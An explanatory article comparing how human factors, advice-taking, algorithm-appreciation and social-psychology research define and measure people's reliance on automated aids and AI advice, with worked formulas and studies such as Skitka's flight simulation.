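# How automation bias differs from advice-taking, algorithm appreciation and deference to authority

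## Four research traditions and the behaviour they share

People often change an answer because another source, such as a colleague, a group, a superior or a machine, gives a different one. Researchers in four fields have studied this behaviour under different names. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call one form of it automation bias. Psychologists of judgement and decision-making study advice-taking. Researchers in management and consumer behaviour compare advice from algorithms with advice from people, and use the terms algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. Social psychologists use the older terms conformity and obedience. Researchers have not settled whether these names refer to one phenomenon or several.

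Suppose a clinician reads a chest scan, sees a small spot on the lung and judges it harmless. An AI system then marks the same spot as probable cancer, and the clinician changes the report to "probable cancer". The patient's file also contains a scan from three years earlier in which the spot is the same size, which is evidence against cancer. The AI system is a decision aid, meaning a system that gives a person a warning, a judgement or a recommendation and leaves the decision to them. Decision aids range from simple alarms to AI models. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of research on AI advisors, makes the same distinction between advisory systems and "performative" ones, which act by themselves.

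Researchers from all four fields would recognise the clinician's change of mind, but none could yet apply their own term to it, because each term depends on facts missing from this description.

### Automation bias

Human factors researchers first studied the problem in aircraft cockpits, where they wanted to know what new mistakes people make once a usually reliable machine does part of the monitoring for them. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and their colleagues introduced the term automation bias in the 1990s. Their 1998 definition, which *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) takes as the standard one, covers errors that come from using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking". That is, people use a decision aid's output as a mental shortcut in place of careful checking, and make an error although better evidence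 was available. A commission error is following the aid's wrong recommendation although available evidence contradicts it. An omission error is missing an event because the aid did not announce it.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a typical experiment. Eighty students sat at a simulated flight display, where they followed a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced events and recommended responses. These students knew that the monitor could fail and that the gauges were always accurate. On six of the 100 events the monitor gave no prompt, and failing to respond counted as an omission error. On six others it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted, and following the recommendation counted as a commission error. The students without a monitor provided a baseline for ordinary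 lapses of attention, but not for commission errors, because they received no recommendations.

A human factors researcher would therefore ask whether the AI system was wrong about the spot, and whether the clinician opened the older scan. If the spot is cancer, the clinician made no error and the term does not apply. If it is harmless, the clinician made a commission error. (An omission error would need a different story, in which the system marks nothing and the clinician misses a visible tumour.)

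Skitka's definition of commission errors covers both people who never verify the recommendation and people who follow it despite contrary indications. Jovchevski and colleagues separate the two. In weak automation bias, a person follows the aid without consulting the evidence against it, as the clinician would by never looking at the older scan. In strong automation bias, the person attends to that evidence and follows the aid anyway. They hold that the strong form involves deference, which they define as treating another's judgement as more credible than one's own simply because of its source. A clinician defers if they let the system's judgement replace their own, but not if they add the marking to the evidence and still conclude that the spot looks dangerous.

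### Advice-taking

Judgement and decision-making researchers study how far people move towards advice, and whether moving more or less would have made them more accurate. Their standard experiment is the judge-advisor system, which Janet Sniezek and Timothy Buckley introduced in 1995. A "judge" answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and gives a final answer. The usual measure, from work by Nigel Harvey and Ilan Fischer in 1997, is the weight of advice, which is how far the judge moves towards the advice as a fraction of the distance between the first answer and the advice. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it. A clinician who first puts the chance of cancer at 20 per cent, hears 80 per cent from the system and settles on 50 per cent has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

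The mistake that advice researchers have studied most is advice discounting, which means giving advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. They started from the worry that people cling to their own opinions, whereas human factors researchers started from the worry that people follow machines too readily.

An advice researcher describing the scan case would need a record of the clinician's first answer and some idea of how often the clinician and the system are each right. The older scan would matter only if it made the clinician's first or final answer more accurate. If the system reads scans much more accurately than the clinician, switching completely to its answer may be sensible, and the researcher would see nothing to correct.

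### Algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion

Research on whether people prefer algorithms or other people goes back to the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book compared expert judgement with statistical prediction and noted that experts were sceptical that a formula could outdo them. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this attitude algorithm aversion, which means following or choosing an algorithm less than a person, often after seeing the algorithm make a mistake. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used the title phrase to name the opposite tendency, in which people follow the same advice more when they believe it came from an algorithm rather than a person.

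The researchers used a judge-advisor system and varied the stated source of the advice. In one experiment, participants guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, all saw the same estimate of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had computed the estimate, others that it was the average guess of people in an earlier study. Both descriptions were true because the algorithm only averaged people's guesses.

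A test of algorithm appreciation needs a comparison with a human source. Someone who rejects an algorithm's answer and keeps their own may distrust algorithms, or may overrate their own judgement and would have rejected a colleague's answer too. Logg and colleagues point out that a choice between oneself and an algorithm cannot distinguish these explanations. For the same reason, the clinician's switch alone is not evidence of algorithm appreciation. The researcher would need to know whether the clinician would also switch if a second radiologist of similar accuracy marked the same spot. A clinician can hardly judge the same scan afresh twice, so researchers usually compare groups given different descriptions of the source.

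### Conformity and obedience

Social psychologists study how other people's agreement, presence or rank affects a person's answers. Conformity means shifting one's answer towards other people's without being ordered to. In Solomon Asch's classic experiments from the 1950s, a group agreed on plainly wrong answers about the lengths of lines. In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for conforming. Under informational influence, people follow others because they take their answer as evidence about what is true. Under normative influence, they follow because disagreeing is uncomfortable or could have bad consequences for them. Obedience means following the orders of someone with a recognised right to give them. In the best-known obedience experiments, which Stanley Milgram published from 1963, an experimenter instructed people to give what they believed were electric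 shocks.

A social psychologist would want to know whether the clinician believes the new report or would still call the spot harmless in a private note. The psychologist would also ask who will see that the clinician disagreed with the system, and whether the hospital requires staff to accept its markings. If it does, the clinician may be obeying the hospital, and the machine only conveys the order. Jovchevski and colleagues exclude such cases from automation bias. They mention doctors in the United States who work with NarxCare, a system that scores the risks of prescribing certain drugs. Doctors who depart from its recommendations may be recorded as "overprescribers" and put their licences at risk, so they can have reason to follow the system even if they don't trust it at all.

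### What each definition requires

The definitions describe overlapping behaviour but require different circumstances. Small changes to the scan case show this.

Automation bias requires evidence that contradicts the system. Without the older scan or any other evidence against the AI system, a clinician who follows a wrong marking is still wrong but does not show automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this consequence. They say a pilot who follows a faulty navigation instruction shows automation bias if the instruments visibly contradict it, but not if nothing does. They also require that the person could realistically have used the evidence, so an older scan that the clinician had no time to open would not count.

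In its standard form, advice-taking requires people to give their own answer before they see the advice. If the clinician sees the marking before looking at the scan, there is no initial answer from which to measure a shift, but the clinician can still make a commission error by following a wrong marking.

Algorithm appreciation requires a comparison with a human source, but not an error or contradicting evidence. Conformity requires other people, usually a group, and obedience requires a right to command. It is not at all clear that software can provide either, although a hospital that endorses the software might.

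One event can meet all these conditions. Suppose the clinician answers first, ignores the older scan, would have kept the original answer if a human colleague had disagreed, and works under a head of department who expects staff to accept the system's markings. Researchers from any of the four fields could correctly treat the case as an example of what they study.

The terms also differ in whether they imply a mistake. Automation bias and advice discounting do, but algorithm appreciation, conformity and obedience do not, since the algorithm, the group or the superior may be right. The most general term that implies a mistake is overreliance, which means following a source more than its accuracy and the other available evidence justify. It covers both human and machine sources and does not specify a cause.

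### The jingle and jangle fallacies

Separate groups of researchers who develop their own vocabularies can fall into two errors, which psychologists call the jingle and jangle fallacies. The jingle fallacy is assuming that different things are the same because they share a name. Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues (2024) trace the idea to Edward Thorndike in 1904 in *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies*. The jangle fallacy is assuming that one thing is several because it has several names. Truman Kelley described it in 1927, using "intelligence" and "achievement" as his example.

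Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, give examples from personality questionnaires of different traits sharing a name and of one trait having several names. Two scales may both be called "orderliness" even though one contains the statement "I do unexpected things", which concerns spontaneity, and the other contains "I can never find anything", which concerns tidiness. The statement "I finish whatever I begin" may measure "grit" in one questionnaire and "conscientiousness" in another. Wulff and Mata attribute part of the problem to research traditions that use different methods and connect theory to observation in incompatible ways, which is a fair description of the four fields here.

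The study of following could contain either mistake. Human factors researchers have called the neglect of a good machine "disuse" since Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley's 1997 paper. Algorithm aversion may be the same thing under a newer name, which would make it a case of jangle. But the term "algorithm aversion" has several meanings. Dietvorst and his co-authors studied whether people still choose an algorithm after seeing it err, and Logg and colleagues complain that later papers cite that work as proof of a general distrust of algorithms. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) uses the term to mean discarding an algorithm in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence in the algorithm's favour, a comparison that cannot separate distrust of machines from confidence in oneself.

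Of the two mistakes, jingle gets less attention. *Beyond redundancy* attributes this to standard statistical tests, which can show that two measures overlap and so lead researchers to look for redundant terms and to be quick to treat real distinctions as unnecessary ones. Merging the four traditions because subjects in all of them change an answer would risk losing real distinctions in the same way.

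### How current papers mix the terms

Many authors merge algorithm appreciation with automation bias. Kornowicz and Thommes (2024), in *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?*, write that the "antithesis of algorithm aversion is algorithm appreciation and automation bias". Yet either can occur without the other. A clinician who follows a correct system more than an equally correct colleague shows algorithm appreciation but not automation bias, because no error results. A clinician who accepts every second opinion unread, whether from a person or a machine, will eventually accept a machine's mistake without preferring machines. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) connects the terms more cautiously. It treats algorithm appreciation as relative to a human source and links only its "unreflective" form to possible overreliance, in which people defer to an algorithm against what they know of the context.

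Authors also disagree about how the terms fit together. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) places algorithm aversion and automation bias at opposite ends of one spectrum. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, treat them as distinct because a person with strong automation bias cannot be averse to algorithms, but a person without the bias is not necessarily averse. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) calls automation bias "also known as overreliance", whereas *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists it among the mental mechanisms that researchers use to explain overreliance, which makes it a cause of the behaviour rather than another name for it.

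Some experiments also mix the traditions. Kahn and colleagues had cadets at the United States Military Academy identify a target, receive advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and answer again. This design is a judge-advisor system with two kinds of advisor, but they present it as a direct measure of automation bias and algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn had already defined automation bias as relying on an aid more than its reliability warrants, a definition that doesn't mention contradicting evidence.

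*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the scan case. The researchers asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, and to do so again two weeks later while seeing an AI system's estimates. They counted it as automation bias when a wrong AI estimate led an expert to abandon a correct first answer. From the same answers, they also measured how strongly the AI estimates influenced the experts' final ones, using a method adapted from advice research. They called this anchoring, the usual name for the undue influence of an initial piece of information.

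In that experiment, the evidence against the machine is the expert's own first answer instead of the gauge or the older scan. Jovchevski and colleagues accept this substitution and cite an earlier report of the same experiment as an instance of strong automation bias. They consider the objection that an expert with little confidence in the first estimate might reasonably trust the system more. They reply that trust is excessive when it goes beyond what the system's abilities warrant, however confident the user feels, and that wrong outcomes reveal the excess. This reply is weak for single cases, because a system that is right more often than the expert will still sometimes be wrong, and anyone who sensibly follows it will sometimes give up a correct answer. A human factors researcher can call that a commission error, while an advice researcher would first ask how often the same habit turned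 a wrong answer into a right one.

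## How each tradition measures following

Whether a pathologist who gives up a correct estimate has shown a bias depends on what the researcher counts and what they compare the count with. All four traditions express following as a number, but the numbers have different denominators, and only some have a benchmark, which is the value the number would take if people followed as well as they could.

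### Errors per opportunity

Human factors researchers count errors and divide them by the chances to make them:

omission error rate = unannounced events missed / unannounced events

commission error rate = wrong recommendations followed / wrong recommendations given

A student in the flight simulation who missed three of the six events that the monitor failed to announce would have an omission rate of 50 per cent. If the same student followed two of the monitor's six wrong recommendations, their commission rate would be 33 per cent.

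For omission errors, the benchmark is the group without the monitor. Skitka gave both groups exactly the same events, so only the additional misses in the group with the monitor count as an effect of it. For commission errors, the benchmark is the gauges, which were never wrong, so participants should not have followed any recommendation the gauges contradicted.

Both error rates come from the 12 events on which the monitor failed. On the other 88, students with the monitor did modestly better than students without it, and neither rate includes that gain. An airline deciding whether to install such a monitor would have to weigh the gain against the errors. It would also need to know how often a real monitor fails, since the experimenters chose the failure rate of 12 in 100.

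### Weight of advice and the best weight

Advice researchers measure how far people move:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A researcher can calculate this ratio without knowing the true answer, but it is unstable when the advice is close to the judge's first answer. A judge who says 100, hears 101 and settles on 103 gets a weight of 3, and if the advice is also 100, the ratio is undefined. Judges who move away from the advice get negative weights. One common remedy is to drop rounds in which the advice is very close to the first answer, then set any remaining weights below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1.

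To call a weight too low, a researcher needs to know the best one. Suppose the judge's first answers and the advisor's answers are both unbiased, so that neither runs too high or too low on average, and suppose their errors are independent. Let J be the variance of the judge's errors, which for unbiased answers is the average squared error, and let A be the variance of the advisor's. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the final error consists of (1 − w) times the judge's error plus w times the advisor's. For independent errors, the variance of that sum is

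(1 − w)² × J + w² × A

The slope of this expression as w changes is −2(1 − w)J + 2wA. The variance is smallest where the slope is zero, which gives

best weight = J / (J + A)

The best weight on the advice is the judge's own variance divided by the sum of both variances. If the judge's errors have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 20 and the advisor's of 10, the variances are 400 and 100 and the best weight is 0.8. A judge who uses that weight has a standard deviation of about 8.9, slightly better than the advisor's 10. Weighting the two estimates equally would give 11.2. When judge and advisor are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5.

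Although the advisor in this example is far better than the judge, the judge's own answer still deserves a fifth of the weight because independent errors partly cancel. That benefit shrinks when the errors overlap. If C is the covariance, which measures how much the two errors move together, the best weight on the advice becomes (J − C) / (J + A − 2C). If the errors in the example have a correlation of 0.5, C is 100 and the best weight is 1, so the judge should adopt the advice in full. Calling 0.8 the ideal weight therefore assumes that judge and advisor err for different reasons, but people and AI systems often err on the same cases.

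The formula can also describe what people believe. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, build a model of advice on the same rule, but they use how accurate the decision maker thinks each source is. A weight of 0.3 then means that the judge believes the advisor's error variance is a little more than twice their own. The judge may combine the two answers sensibly given that belief, even if the belief is wrong. The benchmark for discounting uses the true variances, so a low weight alone can't show whether the judge misjudged the advisor's accuracy or was reluctant to change their answer.

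### Differences between labels and shares who go along

Researchers of algorithm appreciation run the same calculation twice and subtract:

appreciation = weight under an algorithm label − weight under a human label

Researchers measure algorithm appreciation by subtracting the weight people give human advice from the weight they give algorithmic advice. A positive difference is appreciation and a negative one is aversion. Zero means that people treat the two sources equally, but the score doesn't measure accuracy. For example, weights of 0.95 for the algorithm and 0.85 for the human give the same score as weights of 0.20 and 0.10. If the best weight is 0.8, people in the first case follow advice too much and people in the second follow it far too little.

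A score of zero is not always the sensible one either. In the experiment by Logg and colleagues on guessing a stranger's weight, both labels truthfully described the same number, so someone who knew this would have had no reason to treat them differently. But each participant knew only one label, and a person may reasonably expect an algorithm to be better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

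Social psychologists usually measure following as a percentage. In conformity studies, it is the percentage of answers that match the group's on trials where the group is wrong, compared with the error rate of people answering alone. Asch chose lines so unequal in length that people answering alone hardly ever erred, so almost every match with the group's wrong answer is a sign of its influence. Like a commission error rate, this measure counts only the times people follow a source that is wrong, not the times they follow one that is right.

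Researchers usually measure obedience as the share of people who carry out an order in full, which in Milgram's experiments meant continuing to the highest shock. Someone who stopped one step earlier counted as disobedient. The right share depends on whether anyone ought to carry out the order, so it can't be calculated from accuracy.

### One set of answers, three labels

Suppose a group of judges all answer 100 at first, then see advice of 140. Half read that it came from a person, and their final answers average 112. The other half read that it came from an algorithm, and their final answers average 116. The weight on advice is 12/40 = 0.30 for the person and 16/40 = 0.40 for the algorithm.

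The difference of 0.10 is algorithm appreciation. If the standard deviations are again 20 and 10 and the errors are independent, the best weight is 0.8 and the best final answer is 132. Both groups are therefore discounting the advice, the algorithm group somewhat less. If the true answer to this question was 100, both groups moved from a correct answer to a wrong one, which is overreliance, and the algorithm group overrelied more.

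All three descriptions are correct. The judges show appreciation compared with people who saw another label, discounting compared with the best policy over many questions, and overreliance compared with the correct answer to this question.

Even a good advisor is regularly further from the truth than the judge. If errors follow a bell curve, an advisor whose errors have a standard deviation of 10 is further from the truth on about 30 per cent of questions than a judge whose errors have a standard deviation of 20. A researcher who examined only those questions could find that people rely too much on advice, even if they follow it far too little across all questions.

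With numerical estimates, it is unclear what counts as wrong advice. If the true answer were 110, the advice would miss by 30 and the first answer by only 10. Yet the judges who moved to 112 would miss by 2, so following advice less accurate than their first answer would have improved their estimate.

Nothing in these numbers shows automation bias, because they contain no record of what else the judges could have consulted.

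### Two averages of the same weights

An appreciation score also depends on how a researcher averages the data. Liu and Sinchaisri ran a forecasting game in which 69 participants in a university course played city managers. They made estimates, such as how many applications a municipal grant programme would receive, then saw a recommendation and could revise their answers. The recommendation was labelled as coming from "enterprise AI" (described as the city's own decision-support system), "personal AI" (described as an outside assistant) or a human expert.

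For rounds with a single source, the researchers fitted the one weight that best predicted all the final forecasts for that source. They also calculated the weight of advice in each round and averaged it within each participant, then across participants.

| Source | Fitted weight | Average weight of advice |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise AI | 0.65 | 0.38 |
| Personal AI | 0.55 | 0.41 |
| Human expert | 0.55 | 0.44 |

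The enterprise AI has the most influence of the three sources by one method and the least by the other, because a fitted weight counts each round in proportion to the squared gap between the first answer and the advice. If a participant moves 20 per cent of the way to the advice when the gap is 10 and 70 per cent when it is 40, the plain average is 0.45, but the fitted weight is 0.67 because the wider gap counts 16 times as much. The fitted weights in the game exceed the averages for all three sources, so participants evidently tended to move a larger share of the way when the advice was further from their first answer.

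Subtracting the human expert's figure from the enterprise AI's gives appreciation of 0.10 with the fitted weights and aversion of 0.06 with the averages. Neither result would be safe to report. As Liu and Sinchaisri point out, the sources appeared on different tasks in a fixed order, so the tasks could explain any difference. The estimates are also imprecise: the 95 per cent interval for the enterprise AI's fitted weight runs from 0.42 to 0.79.

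Both averages leave out people who never see the advice. In later rounds, participants had to type a code within a time limit to reveal the personal AI's recommendation. They saw it in 50.7 per cent of rounds when the code had four characters and in 24.6 per cent when it had ten. Twenty of the 69 participants never revealed it in ten rounds. Weight of advice cannot be calculated for a round in which the participant did not see the recommendation, although ignoring an advisor altogether is surely part of how much someone follows it.

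### When following counts as misuse

Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), use only error rates to test for overreliance. They infer that people misuse an aid when they make more errors on cases where the aid is wrong than on cases where it is right. The test is appealing because someone misled by the aid will do badly where it fails.

But someone who uses the aid well can also meet the criterion for misuse. Suppose a person is right 80 per cent of the time alone, and an aid is right 90 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 26 cases in 100. The aid is right in 18 of these and the person in 8. Someone who always follows the aid gets the 18 right and the 8 wrong, which cuts their error rate from 20 per cent to 10. They also err on every case where the aid is wrong and on none where it is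 right, which is the strongest sign of misuse under this criterion.

Milder following would also count as misuse under this criterion. If the person follows the aid blindly on a fraction f of cases and otherwise relies on their own judgement, which is wrong 20% of the time, their error rate is f + 0.2(1 − f) when the aid is wrong and 0.2(1 − f) when it is right. The difference is f, so the criterion detects any influence the aid has, even if it is small and beneficial.

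People can meet the criterion for misusing an aid, by making more errors when it is wrong than when it is right, without being influenced by it. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) combined ten datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements on such matters as skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. In cases where one unaided person had disagreed with an AI system, a second unaided person was right 71 per cent of the time when the AI was right and 47 per cent of the time when it was wrong. The second person would therefore meet the criterion despite never having seen the AI's answers. The most likely explanation is that the same cases are hard for both people and machines, which also violates the assumption of independent errors behind the simple formula for the best weight to give advice.

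To show bias, a researcher has to show that the person could have done better by not following the aid. In the example, the person would not have done better by relying on their own judgement, because the aid is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69 per cent. But if the person had time to read a gauge that is never wrong, they could have avoided all ten remaining errors, and the researcher can reasonably ask why they let the aid replace the gauge.

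The definition of automation bias therefore requires the person to have access to contradicting evidence that is more accurate than the aid, not merely independent of it. A second instrument with an accuracy of 85 per cent would still be wrong in 61 per cent of its disagreements with the aid, so following the aid would usually be right.

The pathologists' first estimates likewise count as better evidence only if they are more accurate than the AI's where the two conflict, or if the pathologists can tell which of their own estimates are accurate.

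### Reliance measures in experiments with AI

Most current experiments on AI advice use measures that fall between these traditions. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 such experiments, mostly published between 2023 and 2025, and finds three ways of deciding whether someone has relied on an AI appropriately. Ten use what it calls the traditional view, in which people should accept right advice and reject wrong advice, whatever they thought beforehand. Another ten use the "appropriateness" view, which Max Schemmer and colleagues introduced in 2023 and which considers only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice. The remaining two use the "dominance" view of Federico Cabitza and colleagues, who ask whether the technology's influence on the person helps or harms.

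The three views give the same behaviour different names:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
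| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | No label | Detrimental reliance |

Someone who corrects a mistake thanks to an AI thus shows either appropriate reliance or a beneficial kind of over-reliance, depending on the paper. The last row matters more for measurement, because wrong advice may not have influenced a person who was already wrong, yet the traditional view still counts the case as over-reliance. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) takes the stricter position that nobody can infer reliance when the first answer and the advice agree.

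In the appropriateness view, researchers calculate two rates:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers corrected after right advice / wrong first answers that met right advice

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice / right first answers that met wrong advice

The person who always follows the 90 per cent accurate aid scores 1 (18/18) on relative AI reliance and 0 (0/8) on relative self-reliance. These are the best and worst possible scores, so reporting only one would be misleading. The person's overreliance rate also depends on how it is defined. Raees and Papangelis divide the number of right first answers given up for wrong advice by the number of all disagreements, which gives 8/26, or 31 per cent. The rate is 100 per cent if it means the share of wrong advice that the person accepted, and 10 per cent if it means the share of all cases in which they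 followed the aid into an error. Readers who compare overreliance rates across papers therefore need to check the denominators first.

In Raees and Papangelis's review, 16 of the 22 experiments report final accuracy, the most common objective measure. Thirteen report overreliance and only eight report under-reliance. Weight of advice appears in just one, and the review's appendix gives its formula with the numerator and denominator swapped. The basic design of advice research is much more common than its measure, since 20 of the 22 experiments collect the person's own answer before showing the AI's. None of the objective measures listed in the review records whether the person had better evidence to consult or looked at it, so a high overreliance score in this literature does not by itself show automation bias in the human factors sense.

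### How readily people follow and how well they choose

People may follow advice more often because they have become readier to accept any advice or because they have become better at telling good advice from bad. These changes can be distinguished with signal detection theory, a method psychologists use to separate an observer's readiness to say "yes" from their ability to perceive a signal. Researchers treat right advice as the signal and compare how often people accept right and wrong advice. If both rates rise together, people have become readier to follow advice, whereas a wider gap between the rates usually means they have become better at judging it.

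Berger and colleagues apply this approach to their ten datasets. When advice contradicted a person's first answer, people adopted it 34 per cent of the time if it was right and 20 per cent of the time if it was wrong. They were only slightly better than chance at telling right advice from wrong. The two rates give a d′ ("d-prime"), the usual measure of this ability, of about 0.4, where 0 means guessing.

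Those people also switched too rarely. Correct advice contradicted their first answer in 21 per cent of all cases, and wrong advice did so in 13 per cent. Someone who switched at every disagreement would therefore have been right in about 62 per cent of disagreements. By the same arithmetic, their own choices were right in about 52 per cent. A researcher who looked only at the wrong advice they adopted would have correctly reported overreliance in those cases.

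A change in how readily people follow advice can look like an improvement in their judgement. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people in Germany and Austria whether the prices of used cars were reasonable. Each person saw 16 listings with photographs, technical details and an AI system's verdict, which was right for exactly 75 per cent of the listings. Some saw only the overall verdict. Others also saw the AI's separate verdicts based on the photographs alone and on the technical details alone, or a written explanation, or both.

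Judged by final accuracy, the richer display worked, since the share of correct decisions rose from 61.8 per cent with the bare verdict to 66.9 per cent with everything on display. But people who saw everything followed right advice more often (77.4 per cent against 67.8) and overrode wrong advice less often (35.4 per cent against 43.8). The gap between how often people accepted right advice and how often they accepted wrong advice barely changed, from 11.6 percentage points to 12.8. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the displays made people agree with the AI more but did not help them spot its errors. With only four wrong verdicts per person, the experiment could have missed a small improvement.

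Participants relied more on the AI when they could see that its two partial verdicts agreed. They followed correct advice more often (80.0 per cent instead of 70.8) and caught fewer errors (25.0 per cent instead of 37.5). Seeing the partial verdicts disagree had practically no effect. The researchers had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether the partial verdicts agreed or not, so agreement did not indicate whether the advice was correct.

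Participants in this experiment saw the listing and the verdict together and gave no first answer, so "following" includes everyone who would have reached the same conclusion anyway, and the rates are not comparable with those of Berger and colleagues. The gain in accuracy depended on how often the AI was right. Overall accuracy is the rate of following right advice times the share of advice that is right, plus the rate of overriding wrong advice times the share that is wrong. If the AI had been right on only half of the listings, the same changes in behaviour would have raised accuracy by 0.6 percentage points instead of 5.1.

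## Failing to check: the mechanism behind automation bias

Human factors researchers think automation bias happens mainly because people no longer check other evidence before following an aid, not because they prefer machines.

### From the aid's mistake to the person's

When an aid misses an event or recommends the wrong response, the person using it can correct the error only by looking at other evidence, taking in what it shows, giving it more weight than the aid's output and acting on it. If any of these steps fails, the person repeats the aid's error.

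When the aid gives no message, nothing prompts the person to look, so an omission error often starts with a failure to check. For example, a pilot on autopilot who hears no alert may not compare the altimeter with the flight plan, and so miss a slow drift in altitude. But a person can also look, see something odd and decide that a real problem would have set off the alarm. Alberdi et al. (2009), who studied alerting systems in health care, warn that the term "over-reliance" can mislead researchers about omission errors. These errors have several causes, and the usual remedies of training and new procedures don't address them all.

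When the aid gives a wrong recommendation, the person can test it against the other evidence. They may not test it, or they may find the contradiction and believe the aid anyway. The founding definition, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in *Automation Bias*, allows for both because it describes the aid's cues as replacing vigilant information "seeking and processing".

If automation bias occurs because people don't look at contradicting evidence, designers can help prevent it by putting that evidence where people will notice it. A better display may not help if people see the evidence but discount it. Skitka thought that this second kind of bias would be very difficult, perhaps impossible, to correct.

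### What the monitor gained and cost

In Skitka's flight simulation, students with an automated monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, while students without one missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations, although they knew the gauges and the map were always right. Only one student followed none of the six, and 23 per cent followed them all.

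The percentages in the NASA report do not fully match these counts. It puts the aided students' accuracy on the unannounced events at 65 per cent, but missing 2.44 out of six leaves 59 per cent. The 65 is probably the commission error rate, because 3.92 out of six is 65 per cent. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes the version that Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published in a journal in 1999, and gives figures that match the counts. Students missed 41 per cent of the unannounced events with the monitor and 3 per cent without it, and they followed 65 per cent of the wrong prompts.

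Even so, the students with the monitor did better overall:

| Monitor's output | Events | Handled correctly with monitor | Handled correctly without monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| No message | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| Wrong recommendation | 6 | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

(The students without a monitor saw no messages at all, so for them the rows only identify the events. Subtracting their other scores from their total gives the "about 6".)

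With the monitor, the students handled about 11 more events correctly where it was right and about six fewer where it failed. If they had behaved the same way with a less reliable monitor, the losses would have equalled the gains at about 20 failures in 100 events. People might check more, though, if a monitor failed that often.

A student who did exactly what the monitor recommended, and nothing else, would have handled 88 events correctly, and the aided students averaged 88.67. They caught some of the monitor's failures but mishandled about as many events on which it was right, so they barely improved on its performance.

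The aided students followed most of the monitor's wrong recommendations even though they underrated it, so an exaggerated opinion of the monitor does not explain these errors. On average, they estimated that it was right 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. All of them also remembered that the gauges were accurate.

Students made more errors of both kinds if they thought the monitor made them more accurate, and also if they felt it took over responsibility for the gauges and the map. But the belief about accuracy was correct, at least on average. Someone can know that an aid is useful but imperfect and still fail to check it when it is wrong.

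The students may have used the attention they saved by checking less to do the rest of their work better, but the experiment did not detect this. They did not follow the moving target significantly better than students without the monitor, and they found the experiment just as difficult.

### Failing to look or discounting what one sees

The flight simulation could not show why students followed wrong recommendations, because the gauges were on the screen throughout and Skitka had no record of who looked at them. Three further studies in the same NASA report therefore used written scenarios to separate two explanations. In the first, which the report calls "short-circuited analysis", people act before consulting the other evidence. In the second, discounting, they know what the other evidence shows but give it less weight because it conflicts with a computer.

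The scenarios gave participants the conflicting information, so they did not have to look for it. In the first, 70 students imagined flying a twin-engine plane, hearing a bang and smelling smoke. The computer reported that engine 1 was on fire and recommended turning it off, but the gauges indicated that engine 1 was normal and engine 2 was failing. The students answered a question to confirm that they understood the conflict, then made 18 choices about which engine to turn off.

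For each choice, students were told how reliable the computer and the gauges were, and each could be 90, 80 or 50 per cent reliable. The nearest airport was either close or far. Skitka scored a choice as 1 if the student followed the computer and −1 if the student followed the gauges. Both sources had the same range of reliability, so a student with no preference between them should average about zero. A positive average would mean students discounted the gauges.

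The average was 0.01. With 70 students and a standard deviation of 0.35, the 95 per cent interval runs from roughly −0.07 to 0.09, so the average student is very unlikely to have given the computer even one extra choice out of 18. When one source was more reliable, most students chose it. The students showed no significant preference between equally reliable sources, and the distance to the airport made no difference.

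The average hides a split between students. Individual scores clustered around −0.33 and 0.33, which Skitka reads as a sign that some people systematically prefer gauges and others computers. But the preference may be weaker than this suggests, with students using it only to settle ties. The two sources were equally reliable in six of the 18 choices. A student who always followed the more reliable source and gave all six ties to the computer would have chosen the computer 12 times and the gauges six times, for a score of 0.33. Giving all the ties to the gauges would produce −0.33. Other patterns of choice could also produce these scores.

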